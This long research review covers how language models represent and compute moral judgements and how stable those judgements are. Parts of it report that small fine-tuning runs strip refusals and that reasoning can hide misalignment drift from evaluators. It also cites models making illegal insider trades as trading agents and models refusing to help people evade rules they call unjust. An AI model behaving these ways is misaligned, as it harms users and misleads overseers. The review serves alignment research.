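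"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an example in which removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less once attention layer 18 had stopped raising it.

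Suppose a head adds 0.4 to the margin directly, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.1. The 0.3 difference is self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, measures this difference in the logit of the correct next token for every head in several models. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of ordinary text. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was imperfect, so removing a head still caused a small, noticeable change.

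Some of this repair needs no backup component. A model rescales its final vector before calculating the logits. If removing a head reduces a margin of 4 by 0.4 and shortens the final vector by 5%, the rescaling raises the margin from 3.6 to 3.6/0.95, or about 3.79. This recovers nearly half of the loss without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute self-repair partly to this rescaling and partly to a few neurons that stop suppressing the answer.

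*Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions whether "repair" is the right word. A later component might always subtract three-quarters of what an earlier head adds. If the head adds 0.4, this counterweight subtracts 0.3. Removing the head removes both effects, so the margin falls by only 0.1. This looks like repair even though nothing new has switched on. A researcher can tell a counterweight from a backup by comparing the later component's contribution before and after the removal. A counterweight's contribution starts negative and moves towards zero, while a backup's starts near zero and grows.

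Both kinds of compensation can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more, while the suppression of copying fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. Suppression can't fall below zero, so reducing it can compensate for only a limited loss of copying.

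### Telling a backup from a bystander

A backup head and an uninvolved head can look the same in an intact model, because removing either one has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) distinguishes them by first removing the heads that contribute most to the behaviour, then measuring how much the effect of each remaining head grows.

The test used GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Earlier research had identified three main heads and eight backups for a task that involves moving a name to the end of a sentence. In the intact model, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Removing the three main heads raised this to 94%. A head that still has no effect after the main heads are removed is more likely to be uninvolved in the task, though it might back up a component the researchers left in place.

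The next table applies these tests to the examples above. To hold later outputs fixed, an experimenter records them in the original run and pastes them back in after removing the head, so that later components can't react to the removal.

| Explanation | Remove one head | Remove it and hold later outputs fixed | Remove it with the related heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads share the effect | Margin falls by 0.4 | Falls by 0.4 | Falls by 0.4 for each head |
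| Two heads carry the same signal | No change | No change | Falls by 4 |
| A backup head compensates | Falls by 0.1 | Falls by 0.4 | Falls by 0.4 |
| The head is not involved | No change | No change | Falls no further than without it |

Holding later outputs fixed also blocks any influence the head normally has through later components, so a head that works entirely through them would look uninvolved.

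### The same heads for morals and manners

Liga and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how single components affect moral verdicts. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with one to fourteen billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. They wanted to know whether the attention heads that change a moral answer respond to morality specifically, to norms of every kind, or only to the word "morally" in the prompt.

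They first patched every head on 73 pairs of moral phrases and 32 pairs about neutral matters such as the weather. In each model, they picked the ten heads whose effects differed most between the two groups. They then tested these "located heads" on 227 new pairs: 80 moral, 40 descriptive and 107 that involved other norms, such as prudence, etiquette, craftsmanship and the use of evidence. One prudence pair contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it, and one etiquette pair contrasts greeting the host of a party with avoiding the host. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories had checked all the new pairs.

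To compare heads across pairs, Liga and colleagues calculated each head's share of the patching effects:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effect| over all heads

The ten located heads' combined share was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, which suggests that the heads don't specialise in morality. The ratio of the two shares, averaged over the 14 models, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The heads also responded to luck. Without the word "morally", their share was as large for winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is at issue, as for the non-moral norms.

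The models did depend on these heads. Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and measured how much this reduced the models' preference for the better phrase in each moral pair. The figures below are for prompts containing "morally".

| Heads removed | Typical fall in moral preference |
|---|---|
| Top located head | About 2% |
| First five located heads | About 10% |
| All ten located heads | 23% |
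| Ten heads with the largest shares | 41% |
| Ten random heads | 1% |

Removing the ten located heads reduced the moral preference by 18% when the prompt didn't include the word "morally". For the other norms, the reduction was 28% with the word and 21% without it, so moral verdicts depended on these heads no more than other verdicts did.

The table resembles the example with ten small contributions. One head accounts for about 2%, five for 10% and ten for 23%, so the contributions roughly add up. If the ten heads were mainly copies of each other, removing them all should have reduced the preference by far more than ten times as much as removing one. This is only a rough test, because the figures are medians over different models and come from one ordering of the heads. Even after removing the ten heads with the largest shares, 59% of the preference remained. The percentages don't show whether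 other components supplied that part all along or increased their contribution after the removal.

Weakening the model's preference for good actions over bad ones often left their ranking unchanged. On 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, removing the located heads cut the difference in average score between acceptable and unacceptable actions by 37% to 39%. But acceptable scenarios still outscored unacceptable ones in most possible pairings. The share of pairings in which they did so fell from about 90% to 86% in one prompt format, from 89% to 84% in another, and from 93% to 87% in the third.

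The located heads directly contribute only about 2% of the logit difference between approving and disapproving words. They act mostly through later components, so measuring only direct effects would miss most of their influence.

Replacing the located heads did remove the preference in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, but so did replacing some random sets of ten heads, which suggests that the procedure broke these models. The results were also less clear when models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B". On moral pairs, the located heads mattered more than any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models, so the circuit may be less important in the format that many moral tests use.

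From the output of the located heads, a simple classifier could also identify which kind of norm was at stake in 83% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing. But it did just as well with ten random heads. This is good evidence that many components carry the same information, though not that the model uses every copy. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing or exchanging one direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% and had less effect on other judgements.

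### What shared machinery would mean for robustness

These findings suggest some consequences for robustness, though Liga and colleagues did not test them. If a model uses the same heads to judge theft, bad manners and careless reasoning, damage to those heads should impair all three kinds of judgement. Noise that left the model's other judgements intact would then be unlikely to destroy its moral ones. Later training on any kind of evaluation might also help keep the shared heads working.

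The same arrangement could let unrelated training affect moral verdicts. For example, teaching a model to be harsher about careless writing might make it harsher about broken promises.

Shared components could also explain why some patches between morally opposed models would have no effect. A model that keeps promises and a model that breaks them to help more people both need to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If training changed only which consideration reaches the evaluation heads, those heads would have the same weights in both models. Copying a head's weights from one model to the other would then change nothing, but copying its output might still have an effect, because the head's input can differ between the models.

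For the same reason, sharing would offer little protection against a targeted edit. Ji's copied column reversed every choice between promise and benefit by changing only the input to the rest of the network.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the shared heads in place. The pattern of shares across heads correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 between the base and instruction-tuned versions in six of the seven model pairs, and at 0.78 in the other. But instruction tuning isn't designed to reverse moral priorities, so training that does reverse them might change the pattern more.

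### Directions that substitute for one another

Different ethical systems may share directions in the residual stream as well as attention heads. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports shared endorsement directions for six moral systems in 13 open models. Each system has its own direction within a small "endorsement subspace", but one system's direction can produce the same causal effect as another's. How well the substitution works depends on which system's direction is replaced.

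Blocking a single direction might therefore leave a verdict unchanged because other directions in the subspace can still produce it. The study similarly concludes that a defence tied to one moral direction would miss attacks along perpendicular directions in the same subspace.

A simpler explanation for such substitution is that the directions largely measure the same thing. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, examined this in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They built two steering vectors by subtracting the activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to reason as either a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, or a utilitarian, who judges it by the welfare it produces. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

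Plain prompting clearly separated the frameworks, raising the requested framework's score by 0.75 to 1 point relative to the other's. But the two vectors changed both scores in much the same way. At the strongest setting in the main experiment, between a twentieth and a third of the matched answers were word-for-word identical.

We can split the Kantian vector into s + d and the utilitarian one into s − d, where s is what they share and d is what separates them. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, the part specific to one framework makes up

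(1 − c)/2

of the squared length. A cosine of 0.875 gives about 6%, which is within the 5% to 8% that Xu and Sun found. The shared part corresponded closely to a general request to apply some ethical framework. Steering along d alone, at its natural size within the vectors, recovered only about a tenth of prompting's ability to separate the two frameworks. No edit at a single site recovered more than four-tenths, which suggests that one component rarely controls the choice of framework by itself.

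This doesn't necessarily explain the result from the 13 models, because the amount of overlap depends on how researchers construct the directions. The probes that Reblitz-Richardson trained for six moral themes had average cosines of only about 0.23 to 0.27 with each other, so by that measure the directions are related but far from interchangeable.

Probes also transfer unevenly between ethical systems. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) report that probes trained on questions of duty partly worked on questions of virtue, while probes trained on common-sense morality failed badly on questions of justice. The probes depended partly on the wording of the benchmark templates, so some of this unevenness may have little to do with ethics.

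### Patching many altruism features

If a moral choice depends on many small signals, patching enough of them should change it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision-maker. The model gave away 49.1% on average when told it was generous, 22.1% when told it was selfish, and 46.4% with neither label.

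Zhang and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. They selected 2,048 features, about 0.024% of the total, that consistently separated the generous prompts from the selfish ones. Patching the values of these features from a run on one prompt into a run on the other moved the donations strongly towards those of the first prompt.

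Which features the researchers patched mattered more than how many. Patching a subset of 655 produced nearly the full effect, while patching the remaining 1,393 produced only a small change. Of the 655, 328 were relatively more active on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Giving these features their values from the selfish run lowered the generous model's average donation by 10.3 percentage points. The other 327, relatively more active on tasks about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, lowered it by 1.0 point. A random set of the same size from the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points. The researchers also patched 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features, as well as every feature that had passed their screening, and report that the main result did not depend on the number.

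By the recovery formula, a fall of 10.3 points is about 38% of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. But the model's most likely answer may not have changed, because Zhang and colleagues calculated each donation as an average weighted by the probabilities of different amounts. If the probability of giving nothing rose from zero to 21% and everything else stayed in proportion, the average would fall from 49.1 to 38.8, but an equal split could still be by far the most likely answer.

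The experiment copied signals between two prompts in one model, not between models with different moral training. It also tested the features on a pair of prompts that were among those used to select them, which could exaggerate their effect. Results from other games are more reassuring. In a trust game, players can send money to a partner who may return some of it. A steering vector built from the 655 features raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and reversing the vector lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector had negligible effects on three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not simply make the model give larger numbers.

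### How localisation can mislead

Testing components on the data used to select them is also a problem for claims about moral heads. Some heads will have large effects on a particular set of examples by chance, and a search for the largest effects will favour them. Liga and colleagues found that, on their original pairs, the ten located heads' share was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large for moral pairs as for descriptive ones in 13 of the 14 models. On new pairs, with "morally" in the prompt, the average ratio was 1.19. Better-matched prompts probably explain part of the drop.

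In a cleaner check using only the new pairs, Liga and colleagues chose ten heads on a random half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half. These heads' share was 1.04 times as large on moral pairs as on non-moral pairs, which concern other norms. For ten heads chosen on the non-moral pairs, the share was 1.01 times as large on non-moral pairs as on moral ones. Because these ratios are almost the same, the search had not found heads that were especially important for moral pairs.

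Raw patching effects can also make heads look more specific to morality than they are. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on the original descriptive controls. But the average effect over all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so these differences don't show that all 442 are moral heads. Replacing the controls with non-moral norms in the same "is morally" format reduced this ratio to 1.03. Dividing each head's effect by the total for the pair removes such overall differences.

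Patching along a direction can even identify a signal that the model wasn't using, as Makelov and colleagues have described. Suppose direction p differs between two runs but has no effect on the answer, while direction q affects the answer but has the same value in both runs. A researcher who patches along the diagonal between them, (p + q)/√2, will copy half of the difference in p and add an equal amount of q. The answer changes because the patch gives q a value it had in neither run. A successful patch of this kind shows that the diagonal can control the answer, but doesn't show that the model normally uses it to do so.

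Sparse autoencoders can create the opposite problem by leaving out the relevant signal. On the original pairs in Liga and colleagues' study, the typical autoencoder captured only about 4% of the difference between the two versions of a phrase. Many of the features that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally", and were almost as active for a phrase about a good harvest if the prompt ended in "is morally". If patching such features leaves a verdict unchanged, the reason may be that the autoencoder missed the relevant signal.

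An intervention can work at a layer other than the one where the model makes the decision. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that separates questions framed in terms of rules from those framed in terms of consequences. Adding this direction at any of ten consecutive layers changed the model's judgements. A single copy of the signal could explain all ten results, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream normally remains available to the next.

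Accurately locating a behaviour in a model may not show where best to edit it. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a language model did not identify the best layer to edit to change that fact. In the example with ten heads, the preference for the promise comes from those heads, but editing a later layer to subtract 5 from the margin would reverse the answer without changing any of them.

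## Whether stability carries over to further training and new prompts

Moral answers that stay the same after small random weight changes might still change after further training or in response to new prompts. Noise and rounding push a model's weights in no particular direction, but developers who train it further move its weights in a chosen direction. Researchers also usually test the model on the same prompts before and after a weight change, while users describe their problems in ways that benchmarks don't include.

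### Further training on harmless data

Developers can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on data that contains no harmful examples. According to *SafeTune* (2026), Qi and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2023, when fine-tuning a leading model on a standard set of instructions made it comply with harmful requests more often. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) reports that in a deliberate attack, ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals entirely.

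Let m be the margin in favour of refusing, and L the loss on the new training examples. One step of training changes the weights by −η∇L, so

Δm ≈ −η ∇m · ∇L

If the new examples were unrelated to refusal, this product would be close to zero, as it is for noise. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a random-direction account like this and argues that the evidence contradicts it. In one experiment it cites, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost much of their refusal behaviour within five steps of training on ordinary instructions. In another, altering a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

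Choosing training examples carefully reduces the damage to safety but doesn't eliminate it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Harmful requests succeeded less often when the examples were those whose gradients conflicted least with safety than when they were chosen at random. They still succeeded more than 52% of the time in every condition. All of these results concern refusal, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still internally classifying them as harmful.

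### Drift that reasoning hides

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured something closer to a disposition. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice, the kind of data that can cause emergent misalignment. He then asked the models 180 questions about whether they would take more money, access or autonomy than their task required. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined.

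The table shows the change in the percentage of aligned answers, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% |
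| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

Qwen's behaviour seemed to resist training until nine-tenths of the data were harmful, but only when it was tested with reasoning on. The same weights gave very different answers with reasoning off, and measurements of the model's activations also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide about half as much, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

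A ceiling effect explains part of the gap. After training on correct advice, Qwen gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time with reasoning on and roughly 85% with it off. Fully harmful training lowered that rate by 12 percentage points with reasoning on and 43 with it off. In log-odds, the drops were much closer, at about 1.7 and 2.1. But when 75% of the training data was harmful, the log-odds drops were 0.3 and 1.6, so reasoning does more than start the model further from the threshold.

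Training on correct medical advice hardly changed the self-interest answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 35 requests. Kaplan also placed 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt instead of the training data and found little or no drift with reasoning turned on. The models did not have to weigh one moral consideration against another in any of these tests.

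### What limits the drift

The type of training matters as well as the data. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models' stances on contested topics such as immigration took shape during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, then changed them little. Across three preference-training methods, the largest shift towards or away from any one stance on immigration was 0.18. The paper treats such shifts as minimal, but a change of 18 percentage points could reverse many close verdicts. The preference data may also have contained few pairs that differed in stance, which would have given the models little training signal to change theirs.

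Other researchers try to keep training from changing the directions that matter for safety. *AlignGuard-LoRA* separates the part of an adapter's update that is critical to alignment from the part that serves the new task. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead proposes selecting which examples to train on, because those with the largest gradients do the most damage. These are the examples where the model's predictions differ most from the targets. Methods that confine a repair to one set of directions assume that safety and ability occupy separate directions. *SafeTune* cites evidence that they aren't linearly separable, so protecting one may reduce the other.

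### The claim that models revert

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, an effect they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a text compressor, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. They consider a model trained on a huge pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂, and a few new examples D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older sets less well. Under the theorem's assumptions, its fit to D₂ worsens about |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as its fit to D₁, or roughly 10,000 times as fast if D₁ is 10,000 times larger. Ji and colleagues compare the two sets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

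The theorem describes a model trained on all three sets together, with each set weighted by its size. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining and often uses only the new examples, so the ratio may not hold there. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof relies on an assumed distribution of the data, and that cost prevented them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

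The experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters. In one, the researchers saved three successive checkpoints from a fine-tuning run and trained each on responses written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). Loss also depends on how predictable the training text is, so the difference may only mean that earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable responses.

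In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies, respectively. Models trained on more examples in the first round started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. In related tests, the initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

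The training loss alone can explain part of the faster fall, without any pull back towards pretrained behaviour. Suppose a model gives the safe reply with probability p, and supervised training targets the unsafe one. Each small step lowers the model's margin in favour of the safe reply by an amount proportional to p, so the margin initially falls almost twice as fast at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. This doesn't explain why the more heavily trained versions ended lower. But because the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour, the experiment can't show that neutral training would restore pretrained behaviour.

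*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity as one explanation for the fragility, alongside three that do not require a general pull towards pretraining: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, it depends on a sparse set of weights, and new data can override it if they resemble the safety data. In Kaplan's control, training on 6,000 correct medical answers left the model's self-interest score almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the elasticity claim. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, by contrast, accepts elasticity and builds its method on it.

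It is less clear how reversion would affect moral choice. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate internal directions for five moral foundations in all seven pretrained models it covers. Later training reorganized this existing structure. A model that reverted might therefore keep its moral distinctions and lose only the trained link between them and its answers.

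### Rewording the same conflict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, kept the models' weights fixed and changed the prompts, whereas tests of further training usually do the opposite. The researchers gave four models accounts of everyday conflicts and asked whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also answer that they needed more information. The researchers then edited the accounts in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence or altered an irrelevant detail such as the weather. Persuasive edits added a remark, for instance that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's usual phrases. On a smaller sample, the researchers left the accounts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

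| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| New point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions or fixed labels | 55.0% |

The last figure is partly a product of the scoring, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice.

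The researchers attribute the verdict flips after surface edits largely to random variation, since three runs on the same unedited conflict disagreed in 8.3% of cases. But a flip is counted when one new run differs from the majority of those three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, this should happen only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree among themselves. Random variation would therefore produce flips in about 3% to 6% of conflicts, so surface edits probably had a small effect of their own.

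Uncertainty on the original text predicted which verdicts would flip. The researchers asked each model about 200 conflicts 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts,

NE = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log 5

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. This is 0 if all the verdicts agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five options. Twelve runs with one verdict and three with another give 0.31. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the main analysis, although the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. As entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the predicted flip rate went from 15–25% to 35–55%. The margin account predicts this pattern, because a small margin makes repeated runs disagree and also leaves little resistance to a changed prompt. It also fits the finding that verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the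 time and verdicts against the other party only 8.9%.

Even a correlation of 0.49 explains only about a quarter of the variation, so confident verdicts can also flip. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of conflicts, yet moving its instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts. Models built to reason at length were not clearly more stable, with an overall flip rate of 19.4% when the researchers changed the procedure.

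*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotional images and stories irrelevant to the case could shift moral judgements by more than 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found more stability across languages. Models judged more leniently in Chinese but ranked moral priorities in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Measuring only how harsh the judgements were would have missed this stability.

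### Repeatable answers under a persona

A model can answer consistently when a prompt is repeated and still change its answers when the prompt assigns a different persona. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* measures consistency and sensitivity to personas separately in 15 models. Each model played 100 personas and rated 30 items from a moral questionnaire on a scale of 0 to 5, ten times per item. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the average ratings across personas, averaged over the items.

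Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models, whose repeated answers typically varied by 0.3 rating points, to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers typically varied by less than 0.01. Susceptibility ranged only from about 0.66 to 1.04 points, and its correlation with robustness was −0.03, so the models with the most repeatable answers were not especially resistant to personas.

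High robustness in this sense mainly means that one rating has nearly all the probability. Robustness grows without limit as the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, approaches zero. The researchers suggest that it comes mostly from post-training, because a model's family explained about 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. Families also differ in their pretraining data and architecture, so post-training is only one possible explanation. Susceptibility isn't always a fault, since a model that plays a character with different values ought to answer the questionnaire differently. It was more worrying in Singh's moral-reward experiments, where the persona changed what the model chose to do.

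### Three models that never broke the rule

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested choices with a published scenario that tempts an AI trading agent to use inside information. They changed names, formatting, tool labels and wording in nine combinations, but kept the decision and its trade-offs the same, and ran each version 300 times.

Four of the seven models were highly sensitive to these edits. Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade in 0% of runs under some company names and in 88.7% under another version. The gap between the lowest and highest rates was 71.3 points for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade in 27,000 trials, or in the original scenario at any sampling temperature from 0 to 1.

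These three models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise this well-known test and refuse it. Libert and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, because every version kept the structure of the original scenario. Running more trials with that same structure would not resolve the question.

To get around this, they wrote three new dilemmas and gave them to nine models, most of them newer. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site discovers a chemical leak but is instructed to wait for legal review. With the stakes held fixed, paraphrasing alone changed the rate of a given choice by as much as 99 percentage points. Scores on one dilemma also did little to predict scores on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 overall on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a dilemma about disclosing a bank's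 data policy.

### Equal scores, different models

Training data rarely determine how a model will behave in every new case, so many settings of the weights can score the same on an ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. This is called underspecification. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to predict whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 versions scored about 84% on the usual test. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

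The same thing could happen with moral training. Suppose that in every training dilemma, the alternative to keeping a promise is a workshop that would help one or two more people. The rules "always keep the promise" and "keep it unless the alternative helps at least three more" fit the data equally well. Two models that learned different rules would get the same score on similar dilemmas, and both might keep that score when noise is added to their weights. Their answers would differ only on dilemmas where the alternative helps at least three more people.

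When Kaplan repeated several training runs with a new seed, the results agreed within their margins of error. But two of his Qwen versions that were indistinguishable with reasoning on were 30 points apart with it off, so models that score the same under one set of test conditions can differ widely under another.

### Two readings of a stable answer

A stable moral answer may come from a well-entrenched disposition, which responds to relevant facts but not to irrelevant changes. The answer may instead be saturated, meaning the model favours it so strongly in a familiar type of case that almost no detail changes it. Suppose the margin for refusing an action is 12 and an irrelevant edit lowers it to 11, which is consistent with both explanations. If a new fact makes the action clearly right, the margin should fall below zero with an entrenched disposition but might stay at 11 with a saturated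 answer.

The best evidence for entrenched dispositions comes from models whose behaviour changes with the facts but not with the wording. In the chemical-leak dilemma, several models intervened at an engineer's request regardless of the stakes, but behaved correctly when additional facts settled the matter, for example by removing the need to act at once. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* also provides evidence against a general insensitivity to context. Researchers gave 22 models dilemmas in which the model could break a moral rule, then made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering or replaced strangers with family. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large in models that usually followed the rules as in those that didn't.

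These shifts don't prove good judgement. The added details nearly always favoured breaking the rule, so a general tendency to give way when a prompt adds pressure could produce the same result. In a survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect, whereas most models responded more to explicit benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas didn't predict whether it would respond to the new details as they did.

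The strongest evidence for saturation comes from cases where a model keeps giving a firm answer after the reason for it has gone. In the bank dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the policy details directly, at every level of sensitivity. Libert and colleagues then added facts that made disclosure clearly right in half the cases and clearly wrong in the other half, for instance because the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. They score performance as P = 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices, so Claude's score of 0.43 means that it chose correctly about 72% of the time. If it got every case in favour of disclosure right, it withheld the details in only about 43% of the cases where disclosure was wrong. The models in *Blind Refusal* behaved similarly when they refused to help people evade rules that they recognised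 as unjust in their own replies.

Resistance to further training does not settle whether a model's margin responds to relevant facts, because a large margin takes longer to reverse either way. The measurements below would be more informative, especially if researchers recorded margins as well as choices.

| Measurement | Entrenched disposition | Saturated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a morally irrelevant detail | Margin barely changes | Margin barely changes |
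| Change a decisive fact with an edit of similar length | Margin moves in the right direction, and the answer flips if the fact is strong enough | Margin barely changes |
| Make the forbidden act permissible in a familiar test | The model allows it | The model still refuses |
| Put the same moral conflict in an unfamiliar setting | The answer carries over | The answer may change |

For insider trading, the third test could keep the company, the tip and the pressure to make money, but state that the information was already public. A model that refused because the trade relied on inside information should now be willing to trade, while one that merely recognised the scenario would probably still refuse. The fourth test could move the misuse of confidential information to another setting, such as a sealed-bid auction. Both tests need to check that the model has understood the facts, since a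 model that missed the public announcement would also refuse.

Researchers could run the same cases on copies of the model with noisy weights or further training. If they tested only the original scenario, they would count a copy as stable even if it still refused the illegal trade but had stopped allowing the legal one.
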